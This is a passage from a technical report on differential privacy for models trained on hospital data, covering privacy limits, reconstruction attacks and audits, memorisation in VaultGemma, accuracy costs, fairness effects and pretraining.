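A slightly tighter limit, adapted from earlier work on information leakage, is e^ε/(N − 1 + e^ε). It applies when there are N equally likely candidates and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. With two candidates, it is the same as the limit on membership inference. The table gives its values for longer lists of candidates.

| What the attacker has to guess | Candidates | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
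|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two records | 2 | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Which of 4 weight groups and 5 blood pressure groups a patient is in | 20 | 13% | 51% | 89% | 99.9% |
| A four-digit number | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 69% |
| A nine-digit number | 1 billion | under 0.000001% | 0.000002% | 0.000015% | 0.002% |

An ε of 10 thus protects a nine-digit patient number very well but hardly protects a patient's weight and blood pressure groups. The protection for records with many unknown, unrelated columns is closer to that for the patient number. Balle and colleagues show that ε can grow almost in proportion to the number of columns before close reconstruction becomes likely. Suppose a record consists of 20 scaled measurements, the attacker knows only that the record, as a vector, has length at most 1, and a guess counts as correct if it lies within 0.5 of the truth. The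 chance of a correct guess is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, without the model, and at most about 2% with a model trained at ε = 10.

An attacker targeting hospital data usually knows more than this. Age, weight, blood pressure and diagnoses are correlated, and a colleague or relative will know many of them. The candidates also aren't equally likely. If 90% of patients don't smoke, someone who has never seen the model can guess "non-smoker" and be right 90% of the time. Seeing a model trained at ε = 1 can raise their certainty about a particular non-smoker to at most 96%. Neither figure is reassuring, but most of that certainty comes from the high share of non-smokers rather than from the model.

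### A tighter limit for DP-SGD

The formula in the table holds for every differentially private method, so it overstates the risk for most of them. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) calculated a limit specific to DP-SGD and built an attack to test how closely it could be approached.

The attacker knows every patient's record except one, sees the noisy gradient from every training step, and has a shortlist of candidates for the missing record, usually ten. Subtracting the known patients' gradients from each noisy sum leaves the missing patient's clipped gradient plus the noise. For each candidate, the attacker works out the gradient it would have produced at that step, multiplies it entry by entry with the remainder, and adds up the results over all the steps. The true record tends to get the highest total because its gradients point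 the same way as the remainder, while the noise points in random directions.

An attacker who guesses at random among ten candidates is right 10% of the time. Hayes and colleagues trained for 100 steps at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, varying the share of the data used in each step and adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. When each record had a 99% chance of being in any batch, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. When the chance was 1%, the limit fell to about 20% and the attack's success rate to about 15%. The general formula gives a limit of 86% in both cases.

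The two training runs had the same ε, δ, privacy unit and definition of neighbours, yet one exposed the missing record about twice as often as the other.

For full batches, the limit has a simple form:

Φ(√T/σ − z)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x, and z is the value that such a draw exceeds with probability κ. With the settings that gave ε = 10 earlier, √T/σ is 2. The limit is then 76% for ten candidates, 64% for the 20 combinations of weight and blood pressure, and 4% for a four-digit number. The 4% limit is far below the 69% in the table, and the difference could affect whether a TRE allows a model to leave.

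An attacker without a shortlist has to search through every possible image. The best such attack that Hayes and colleagues tried also used all the gradients. It began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small photographs.

### Auditing

A privacy audit works in the opposite direction, from the success of an attack to a value of ε. The auditor picks a canary that the model is likely to memorise, trains many models with it and many without it, and counts how often an attack reports it in each group. The inequality between the two rates then gives

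ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the attack reports the canary in 300 of 1,000 models trained with it and in 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 30, which suggests an ε of at least 3.4. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 2.7. If the researcher stated an ε of 2, there is a mistake in the code or the accounting. The audit that found an ε of at least 2.79 when the stated value was 0.21 used this kind of reasoning.

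If the researcher stated an ε of 8, the result is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it. A better attack might have given a lower bound of 7, or one of 12, which would contradict the claim. The number of models also limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. Even if the attack made no mistakes in 2,000 models, the auditor could claim only that ε is at least 5.6. To demonstrate an ε of 10, the auditor would need more than 80,000 models trained without the canary and no false alarms.

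How close an audit gets to the stated ε depends mostly on what the attacker can see. Hayes and colleagues cite 2021 work by Nasr and others in which membership attacks with access to every intermediate gradient showed that the calculated ε can be exact. An attacker with that access can therefore learn as much as DP-SGD's accounting allows. Attackers who see only the finished model do much worse. Randomness in the starting weights also hampers attacks. Balle and colleagues mention an earlier audit by Jagielski and others that found tighter lower bounds on ε when the starting weights varied less.

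A TRE usually releases only the finished model, so the weaker attacker is the more realistic one. The true ε of such a release may therefore be lower than the stated one. Hayes and colleagues note that researchers have proved this in some settings simple enough to analyse mathematically. A low audit result is much weaker evidence, because it can equally mean that the auditor's attack was poor.

Training a large network thousands of times is infeasible. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski published an auditing method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the results of the tosses for the canaries on which the attack gives the strongest evidence. If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being correct. With 90 correct guesses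 out of 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.6, and with 100 out of 100, at least 3.5.

This takes few enough resources for a TRE to repeat whenever it updates its wrapper. The TRE should use a test copy, because adding a few hundred invented patients could harm the released model.

### Memorisation in privately trained language models

*The Secret Sharer*, by Carlini, Liu and colleagues, tested for memorised text directly by planting secrets in the training data. When they repeated the experiment with differentially private training, the model no longer assigned the secret a meaningfully higher probability than the alternatives, even with so little noise that ε was too large to guarantee anything.

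Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, is a test on a far larger scale. Google trained it with differential privacy from the first step, on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for Gemma 2, an earlier, non-private model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *VaultGemma*. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61.

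To measure memorisation, the team drew about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the sample. They counted a sample as exactly memorised if all 50 matched, and as approximately memorised if the continuation was within 10% of the original, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Every non-private Gemma model had memorised a detectable share of its samples, but VaultGemma had memorised none. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's design and training recipe, even though newer Gemma models had memorised less than older ones.

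If the samples were random, finding none in a million means the true rate for this test is probably below three in a million. This result doesn't rule out leaks that other prompts might trigger, or a membership attack, which needs much less than 50 tokens of verbatim text.

The formal guarantee of ε = 2 applies only to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. The software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a person whose life story fills ten sequences has an ε of 20. Some documents could also appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and *VaultGemma* treats each repeat as a separate unit. For a sequence that occurs seven times, ε is 14 and the limit on the probability ratio is about 1.2 million. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most repeated text, which ordinary models are also most likely to memorise.

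The δ is also larger than it looks. The data contain 13 trillion tokens, enough to fill about 12.7 billion sequences. One divided by that number of sequences is 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The usual advice is to keep δ well below this value, but the stated δ is slightly above it. DP-SGD doesn't fail by publishing whole records, so this weakens the guarantee more than it creates a practical danger.

Even so, the test result is impressive, and the reason for training privately from the start also applies to hospitals. Sinha and colleagues point out that when a developer privately fine-tunes an ordinary model, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A TRE that did this with clinical notes would protect its patients, but not the people whose details the model had already memorised.

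### When epsilon is large

People can reasonably disagree about whether an ε of 10 or more gives enough protection. The formal guarantee allows a membership attacker to go from an even chance of being right to near certainty, and a future attack may come close to that limit. In experiments, however, reconstruction without a shortlist of candidates fails at an ε of 100, and planted secrets stay hidden at much higher values.

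The experiments with shortlists explain most of the gap. Attacks mostly fail at large ε because the attackers lack information. When Hayes and colleagues supplied it, their attack came very close to the limit, including at ε = 10. Someone attacking a hospital's model will normally lack the intermediate gradients, as long as the TRE doesn't release them or save the model at every step, and will rarely know all the other patients' records. But they may well have a shortlist, because many columns in a health table have only a handful of possible values.

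This makes a large ε more defensible for some releases than for others. An ε of 10 may be enough when the database covers everyone in a region, so that membership reveals little, and the risk is that somebody recovers a long and unpredictable record. But if everyone in the training data has cancer, membership reveals the diagnosis, and the formal limit at ε = 10 gives almost no protection. The TRE would then be relying on the attacker's ignorance, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

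### Choosing a value

In the best-known guidance, *Making ML models differentially private*, Google engineers Ponomareva and Kurakin (2023) divide guarantees into three tiers and advise developers to aim for the strongest they can manage.

| Tier | ε | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 1 | Strong, but often costs large models much of their accuracy |
| 2 | At most 10 | Reasonable |
| 3 | Above 10 | Weak; better than no guarantee, but not enough by itself to show that data are anonymous |

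For the third tier, they suggest further measures such as audits. They base the boundary at 10 on convention rather than calculation, describing it as a widely used goal that nobody had documented. The tier below that boundary covers a very wide range, since it includes both ε = 2, which limits the probability ratio to 7.4, and ε = 10, which limits it to 22,000. Hayes and colleagues set a stricter standard for membership inference, saying that meaningful protection requires an ε of about 1. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* acknowledges that it is unclear how small ε must be, and that useful models often need an ε that gives only a weak theoretical guarantee.

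NIST's 2025 guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, place ε at the top of a pyramid of factors, where each level depends on the ones below. The lower levels include whether the software is correct and who can access the raw data. A TRE that lowers ε from 5 to 1 gains nothing if its wrapper calculates ε wrongly. Ponomareva and Kurakin similarly list what developers should publish alongside ε, including whether the guarantee covers tuning and whether it covers only the final model or every saved version.

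Organisations that have used differential privacy on real data have often chosen an ε near or above 10. Google reported an ε of 8.9 for its first production network with a formal guarantee, a model that suggests the next word to people typing in Spanish. That guarantee covers everything on one device. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 figures that states use to draw their electoral districts. VaultGemma's 2.0 is much lower, but it covers a page or two of text rather than a person, so the three values can't be ranked by how much protection they give.

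A TRE doesn't have to copy any of them. Balle and colleagues propose that developers agree with the people affected on what would count as a successful attack, estimate the attacker's chance of success before the release (κ), and decide how high it may rise afterwards. Suppose a patient's diagnosis could be any of 100 equally likely codes, and the data governance committee will accept a rise from 1% to 5%. Under the general limit, κ · e^ε, ε can be at most ln 5, or about 1.6. For a network trained with full batches, the tighter limit for DP-SGD allows an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 0.00001, so the same protection needs noticeably less noise.

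The same method works for membership. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody took part in a cancer study, and the committee wants to keep the attacker's certainty below 30%, the odds can rise by a factor of at most 3.9, so ε can be at most 1.35. The weak point is the assumption that the attacker starts from 10%. A neighbour who has seen the patient going into the clinic might start from 50%, and at the same ε could end up 79% sure.

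## What private training costs in accuracy

A privately trained neural network usually makes more mistakes than an ordinary one, and the gap tends to widen as ε gets smaller. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, private training lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points if the network has already learned from billions of other images, and by nearly fifty if it starts from random weights.

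### Clipping, noise and a limited number of steps

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trace the accuracy loss to three features of DP-SGD: it clips each record's gradient, adds noise, and can run for only a limited number of steps under the privacy budget.

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose a model with a single parameter θ predicts length of stay. Nine patients stayed for 2 days and one stayed for 32. If the loss is ½(θ − x)², where x is a patient's actual stay, each patient's gradient is θ − x, and ordinary training ends at the average, 5 days. With a clipping norm of 1, the tenth patient's gradient can't exceed 1 in size, however long her stay. The other nine gradients together balance it when θ is about 2.11, so training ends there. Adding more patients in the same proportions doesn't change this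 result. A clipping norm of 27 would restore the 5-day average, but the noise, which is proportional to the clipping norm, would be 27 times as large.

De and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a wide range of small clipping norms gave nearly the best accuracy, as long as the researchers adjusted the learning rate to match. This suggests that the added noise usually reduces accuracy more than the bias from clipping does.

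Noise hides patterns that only a few patients share. Full-batch training for 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 25 gives ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001. Suppose a few patients have a rare disorder, and at every step each of their gradients pushes the same weight in the same direction with the full length R, the clipping norm. Over 100 steps, one patient's gradients add up to 100R, while the noise in that weight adds up to a standard deviation of 250R. One patient contributes 0.4 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably, as the guarantee requires. Twenty such patients together contribute 8 standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

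This calculation assumes the best case. Real gradients are often shorter, shrink as the model improves and spread over many weights, so a network needs more patients than this to learn the pattern. The result depends on the number of patients with the disorder, not on their share of the dataset.

Longer training normally improves accuracy, but at a fixed ε the noise in each step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps. De and colleagues found that each batch size has a best number of steps. Stopping earlier leaves the network undertrained, and training longer requires too much noise.

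### More records and larger batches

With ten times as many patients, the average gradient has a tenth as much noise. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* cites theoretical results showing that, with enough data, a private algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error, even at a small ε, though getting enough data is difficult in practice.

Increasing the batch size improves accuracy most when batches are small. Sampling then keeps ε low, but ε rises steeply if the noise multiplier falls much below about 0.5. Near that value, halving the batch almost doubles the noise in the average gradient. Once batches are large, the noise multiplier has to rise in proportion to the batch size to keep ε fixed, so increasing the batch size further helps less. In De and colleagues' experiments at ε = 8, raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 images increased accuracy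 from 66.3% to 70.0%.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how the noise changes when a developer doubles the batch size, the number of people in the data or ε. Increasing only one brings diminishing returns, but increasing them together keeps reducing the noise. This follows from the privacy accounting alone, so it should hold for hospital data as well as for text.

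### Image classification

Abadi and colleagues applied DP-SGD to deep networks in 2016. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, their private network was 73% accurate at ε = 8, compared with 80% for the non-private version. The private network had some help from public data, because they took its early layers from a network trained on a similar collection, CIFAR-100.

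Many researchers concluded that large networks were unsuitable for private training, because the total noise added during training grows with the number of weights. De and colleagues showed that careful training overcomes much of the problem. They started with a 40-layer network that was 50.8% accurate on held-out CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8. Group normalisation raised accuracy to 66.3%, and larger batches raised it to 70.0%. Standardising the weights in each layer added about one percentage point.

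Training on 16 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image then brought accuracy to 78.4%. The software averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so each image still contributes one clipped gradient and ε doesn't change. Averaging the network's weights over recent steps brought accuracy to 79.7%, and because this is post-processing, it doesn't change ε either. The final version, with a still larger batch, reached 81.4% on the official test images.

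| Task and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues | – | 95% | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, partly pretrained, Abadi and colleagues | – | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 from random weights, De and colleagues | 56.8% | 65.9% | 81.4% | Over 95% |
| ImageNet from random weights, De and colleagues | – | – | 32.4% | At least 86.7% |
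| ImageNet after 4 billion other images, De and colleagues | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

The 86.7% in the fourth row is the best result from ordinary training on ImageNet alone and comes from a different network. De and colleagues didn't count their search for good settings against the privacy budget, so their figures are somewhat optimistic.

At ε = 1, privately trained deep networks did worse on CIFAR-10 than an older method that trained a simple classifier on hand-designed image features. The older method was 60.3% accurate with privacy and only about 71% accurate without it. A simple model can therefore be the better choice when ε is small, even if it would be a poor choice otherwise.

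The accuracy of models trained privately from random weights has since improved slowly. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, in *Position* (2022, later updated), give 39.4% as the best ImageNet result at ε = 8. The lower-memory private version of Adam described in *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) still reached slightly less than 39.2%.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. However, the method protects only the images, not the labels. In a hospital dataset, the label is often the diagnosis, which may be the most sensitive item in the record.

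The last row of the table shows the effect of pretraining. A developer first trains a network on public data without privacy, then fine-tunes it by training it further on the confidential data with DP-SGD. The network can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so it has much less to learn during private training. Pretraining on ImageNet raised De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 81.8% at ε = 8, and *DP-MicroAdam* has since reached 83.6%.

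### Language models trained from scratch

Scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. McKenna and colleagues worked out private versions of these laws by training language models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, both without noise and at 18 noise levels. They then calculated which combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size would produce each noise level, so they could use a single set of training runs to study many privacy budgets.

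The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best model has about 100 million parameters if trained privately and about ten billion if not. The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

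Ponomareva and Kurakin call extra computation the best way to reduce the loss of accuracy, but McKenna and colleagues show that it helps only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, using more than about 10²⁰ operations brings little or no improvement. Beyond that, only data from more people or a larger ε will help. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model well could require data from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

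Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training text to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for training without noise.

Google used these methods to plan VaultGemma, its billion-parameter model with ε = 2. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

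| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA | Everyday social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

*VaultGemma* describes private models as about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores much higher. The largest gap to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, where many answers are facts that appear in few documents, which private training is expected to make harder to learn.

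Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3 being a newer model with different training data, rather than from private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and an ordinary Gemma 2 model that was trained on the same mixture of text but has about twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles on given topics and used another language model to check every claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though these articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

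### Private fine-tuning of language models

A hospital is much more likely to fine-tune an existing language model than to train one from scratch. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2022 work in which private fine-tuning of models such as GPT-2 gave strong results on standard language tasks. Pretraining had already taught these models the language, so fine-tuning only had to adapt them to the task, which is easier than teaching them new facts.

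Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and related subjects and 231 about science. They chose only articles created after GPT-J's training data ended, so the model couldn't have seen them. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The table shows the share of claims in the articles GPT-J generated that the real articles supported.

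| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points on the AI topics. Private fine-tuning added only 0.9 points at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the model did no better than without fine-tuning. On the science topics, where GPT-J probably knew many of the concepts already, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the gain. These differences are small, and the one between ordinary and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 on AI topics may be due to chance.

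Human checkers found a clearer difference. In the better articles on AI topics, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those made by the private model trained at ε = 16.

The private models made more false claims than the ordinary one, but they often had better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts real text. Perplexity alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge summaries has to check the facts in those summaries as well.

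In a separate experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each one appeared. Training made 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none even at 60. These thresholds depend on dataset size and training settings, so they don't transfer directly to clinical notes. Still, at ε = 13 or below, the private model failed to learn facts that appeared in 60 separate records and so were not private to one person.

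Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model often writes something false instead of leaving out what it has failed to learn, because the noise added during training spreads its probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Facts that GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning were largely unaffected.

### Medical images

Most of these benchmarks are everyday photographs or web text. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* tests private training on two medical collections. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, with labels for five conditions. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded for damage from diabetes. The table gives the AUC of the same type of network in each case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

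| Images | Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Random weights | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.873 |
| Chest X-rays | Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Retinas | Random weights | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.620 |
| Retinas | Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.693 | 0.808 | 0.836 |

The pretrained network for retinas loses only 0.028 in AUC at ε = 8, but this understates the accuracy lost to private training because the non-private network used for comparison is itself weak. The best published model for the same task has an AUC of 0.951, which is 0.143 above the private one. For chest X-rays, the best published private results are 0.863 at ε = 1 and 0.892 at ε = 8, against 0.937 without privacy. These results are more encouraging, but they required a dataset far larger than most hospital studies have.

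The privacy unit in these experiments is one image. CheXpert has about 3.5 images per patient, so protecting whole patients at the same ε would take more noise and reduce the AUC.

The techniques that worked well on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on medical images. Normalisation generally helped. Larger batches improved most of the X-ray models but not the retina models, probably because the retina dataset was smaller and left too few training steps. Using several altered copies of each image usually helped the X-ray models but generally reduced the AUC of the retina models. A TRE can't assume that the techniques that work best on a popular benchmark will suit its own data.

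*Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) creates private synthetic versions of the features that a pretrained network extracts from images, then trains a small classifier on them. It reports record accuracy on both everyday photos (CIFAR-10) and tissue images used in cancer research (Camelyon17), so at least some methods work on both kinds of data.

### A few hundred or a few thousand patients

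Many health studies have far fewer records than CheXpert. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* left out most public retina datasets because they have fewer than 100 images, too few to expect private training to work.

The table shows how quickly the noise grows as datasets shrink. It compares the length of the noise in each average gradient with R, the greatest possible length of the average clipped gradient. The figures are for a hypothetical small network, with one layer of 32 units and 705 weights, that predicts readmission from 20 measurements. Training uses full batches at ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001.

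| Patients | Noise with 100 steps | Noise with 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.33R | 4.2R |
| 2,000 | 0.33R | 1.05R |
| 10,000 | 0.07R | 0.21R |

The average gradient is usually much shorter than R because patients' gradients partly cancel. The noise also partly cancels across steps, so training can succeed even when the noise in a single step is longer than the gradient. But with only 500 patients, the model can learn little except a strong, simple pattern.

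Raising ε can offset the extra noise that comes with a smaller dataset, but it greatly weakens the privacy guarantee. For the same number of training steps, a model trained on 2,000 patients would need an ε of about 12 to have as little noise as one trained on 10,000 patients at ε = 2. With 500 patients, ε would have to be about 70.

A simpler model often works better. Logistic regression on the same 20 measurements has only 21 weights, so the noise for 500 patients and 100 steps falls from 1.33R to 0.23R. Park and colleagues' private linear SVM, another simple model, did well with only 366 records, though it needed well-chosen settings.

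Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained small networks on tables with more rows to predict income, employment, bar exam results and rearrest. At ε = 5, private training lowered all three of their overall performance measures, including accuracy and AUC. Tables of personal characteristics with a yes-or-no outcome resemble hospital data more closely than photographs do, though none of these tasks is clinical.

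### Who loses the most accuracy

Private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than it does on average. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) tested this on handwritten digits, after cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network still recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With private training at an ε of about 6, the network recognised 98% of twos but only 77% of eights.

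"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" (2019) shows that private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. A network that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lost more on tweets in African-American English, which had 1,000 training examples against 60,000 in standard American English. Groups for which the model trained without privacy was already less accurate tended to lose the most.

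Clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, both reduce accuracy on rare classes. A network makes larger errors on a class it has seldom seen, so the gradients are longer and clipping removes more of them. Early in training, the average gradient for the eights had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the eights from 97% to 93%. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three eights, so their combined gradient was small compared with the noise. Accuracy on the eights fell most when clipping and noise were combined.

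In medicine, the people for whom private training reduces accuracy include patients with rare conditions. Feldman's argument that a model must memorise some rare cases to predict well also suggests that private training will be less accurate on such cases. A common remedy for imbalanced data is to count rare examples several times during training, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this breaks the privacy bound, because one record can then change the sum of gradients by more than the noise is meant to cover.

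A group's size is only one cause of unequal accuracy loss. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the common classes and 68 for the rare class. On two tables of personal data, however, the minority group did not always lose more. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces the unequal loss to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences in how strongly each group's features show up. Collecting more records from a small group addresses only the imbalance.

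Researchers have tried setting a separate clipping norm for each group or adding a fairness condition to the training objective, but both remedies require a group label for each patient. Another remedy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks all the gradients by a common factor instead of shortening only the long ones. This preserves each patient's relative influence on the model and doesn't require group labels.

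Demelius and colleagues tested whether the unequal loss arises mostly because researchers reuse settings from ordinary training, trying up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning the private model directly often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but did not reliably remove the unequal loss. DPSGD-Global-Adapt also seemed sensitive to its settings. On the income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, so a TRE that checks only one measure could miss the problem.

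PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), a different training method, may reduce the gap between groups. It trains separate models on data from separate groups of patients, then combines their answers by vote, adding noise to the vote counts. *SoK* (2023), a survey, cites experiments in which PATE also affected groups unequally, but less than DP-SGD did at similar levels of privacy.

The groups that lose the most accuracy may also get the weakest protection. The stated ε is an upper limit for every record, but a record whose gradients are usually shorter than the clipping norm has a smaller individual ε. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates these individual values. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. On face images, it was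 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest.

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that makes privacy risk more equal across groups. This version usually reduced the risk for the worst-protected groups without raising it for others, though accuracy fell slightly. It did not remove existing differences in the models' predictions, so a hospital would need to address those separately.

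### Pretraining on public data

Pretraining is the most effective known way to recover lost accuracy. The best private ImageNet result that Tramèr and colleagues cite is 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1, from a model pretrained on about four billion web images. That is slightly better than the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone, and more than twice the best accuracy reached by private training from random weights at ε = 8.

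Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when its ε doesn't cover the web pages and images it was pretrained on. Someone who puts a telephone number on a research paper expects readers to use it for questions about the paper, and hasn't agreed to let a model repeat it elsewhere. Someone else may also have posted a person's information, perhaps by mistake. Even ImageNet, a carefully labelled collection, contains nudity and pictures of children.

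If such a model reveals someone's details, its developer can only answer that those details weren't in the protected part of the data. Tramèr and colleagues worry that this would damage trust in differential privacy, even where organisations apply it to all the data.

They also doubt that the benchmark results carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before it is trained on any "private" images. Medical images are much less common on the web. A third concern is that the best pretrained models are often too large to run on users' own devices, so users have to send their data to somebody else's computers. A TRE would have to run such a model inside its own facility.

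*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) finds that pretraining on public data improves the accuracy of private training on three datasets, even when the public and private tasks are extremely different. Its theoretical explanation assumes that both tasks depend on the same small set of underlying features, so private training only has to learn how to combine them.

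The medical results partly support this. Pretraining on everyday photographs raised the AUC for retinal images at ε = 8 from 0.577 to 0.808. It helped much less with chest X-rays, where at ε = 1 a linear classifier had a higher AUC with hand-designed features (0.774) than with features from the ImageNet network (0.750). A large model pretrained on two billion web images also needed fine-tuning on the private data. Without it, the model's AUC was 0.591 on X-rays and 0.507 on retinal images, where 0.5 is chance.

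None of this answers the objection about privacy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data from people who have explicitly agreed, but leave open whether such data would work as well. Google made VaultGemma's pretraining private too. A hospital that privately fine-tuned VaultGemma would have a privacy guarantee for both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, but would start from a model with far less factual knowledge.

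For a TRE, the objection is mostly about whether the release is labelled honestly. If the pretrained model is already public, releasing a fine-tuned version reveals little about the web data that people couldn't get from the original. The TRE's main duty is to its patients, and the ε covers their data. But the release should name the pretrained model and state that the guarantee doesn't cover that model's training data.

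The debate matters less for models trained on tables of measurements, because there is often nothing suitable to pretrain on. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) notes that public images and text are plentiful and useful even when they differ from the private data, while public tables similar enough to a confidential dataset are rare. It cites the release of Israel's birth registry by Hod and Canetti, who worked in a locked-down environment much like a TRE. They used public data to narrow down the settings and to estimate how much accuracy they would lose at each level of privacy.

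## Whether differential privacy should be the default

A default applies when nobody makes a deliberate choice, and here it also determines whether researchers have to justify adding noise during training or leaving it out. The choice matters more than most software settings because, as *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can withdraw a model's weights after sharing them, and recipients can copy and examine them without limit.

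### The case for a default

The main argument for making differential privacy the default is that the guarantee given by ε holds whatever an attacker knows and whatever methods they use, including ones nobody has invented yet. TRE staff who rely on attack tests have to predict both, and their predictions have to hold for as long as copies of the model exist.

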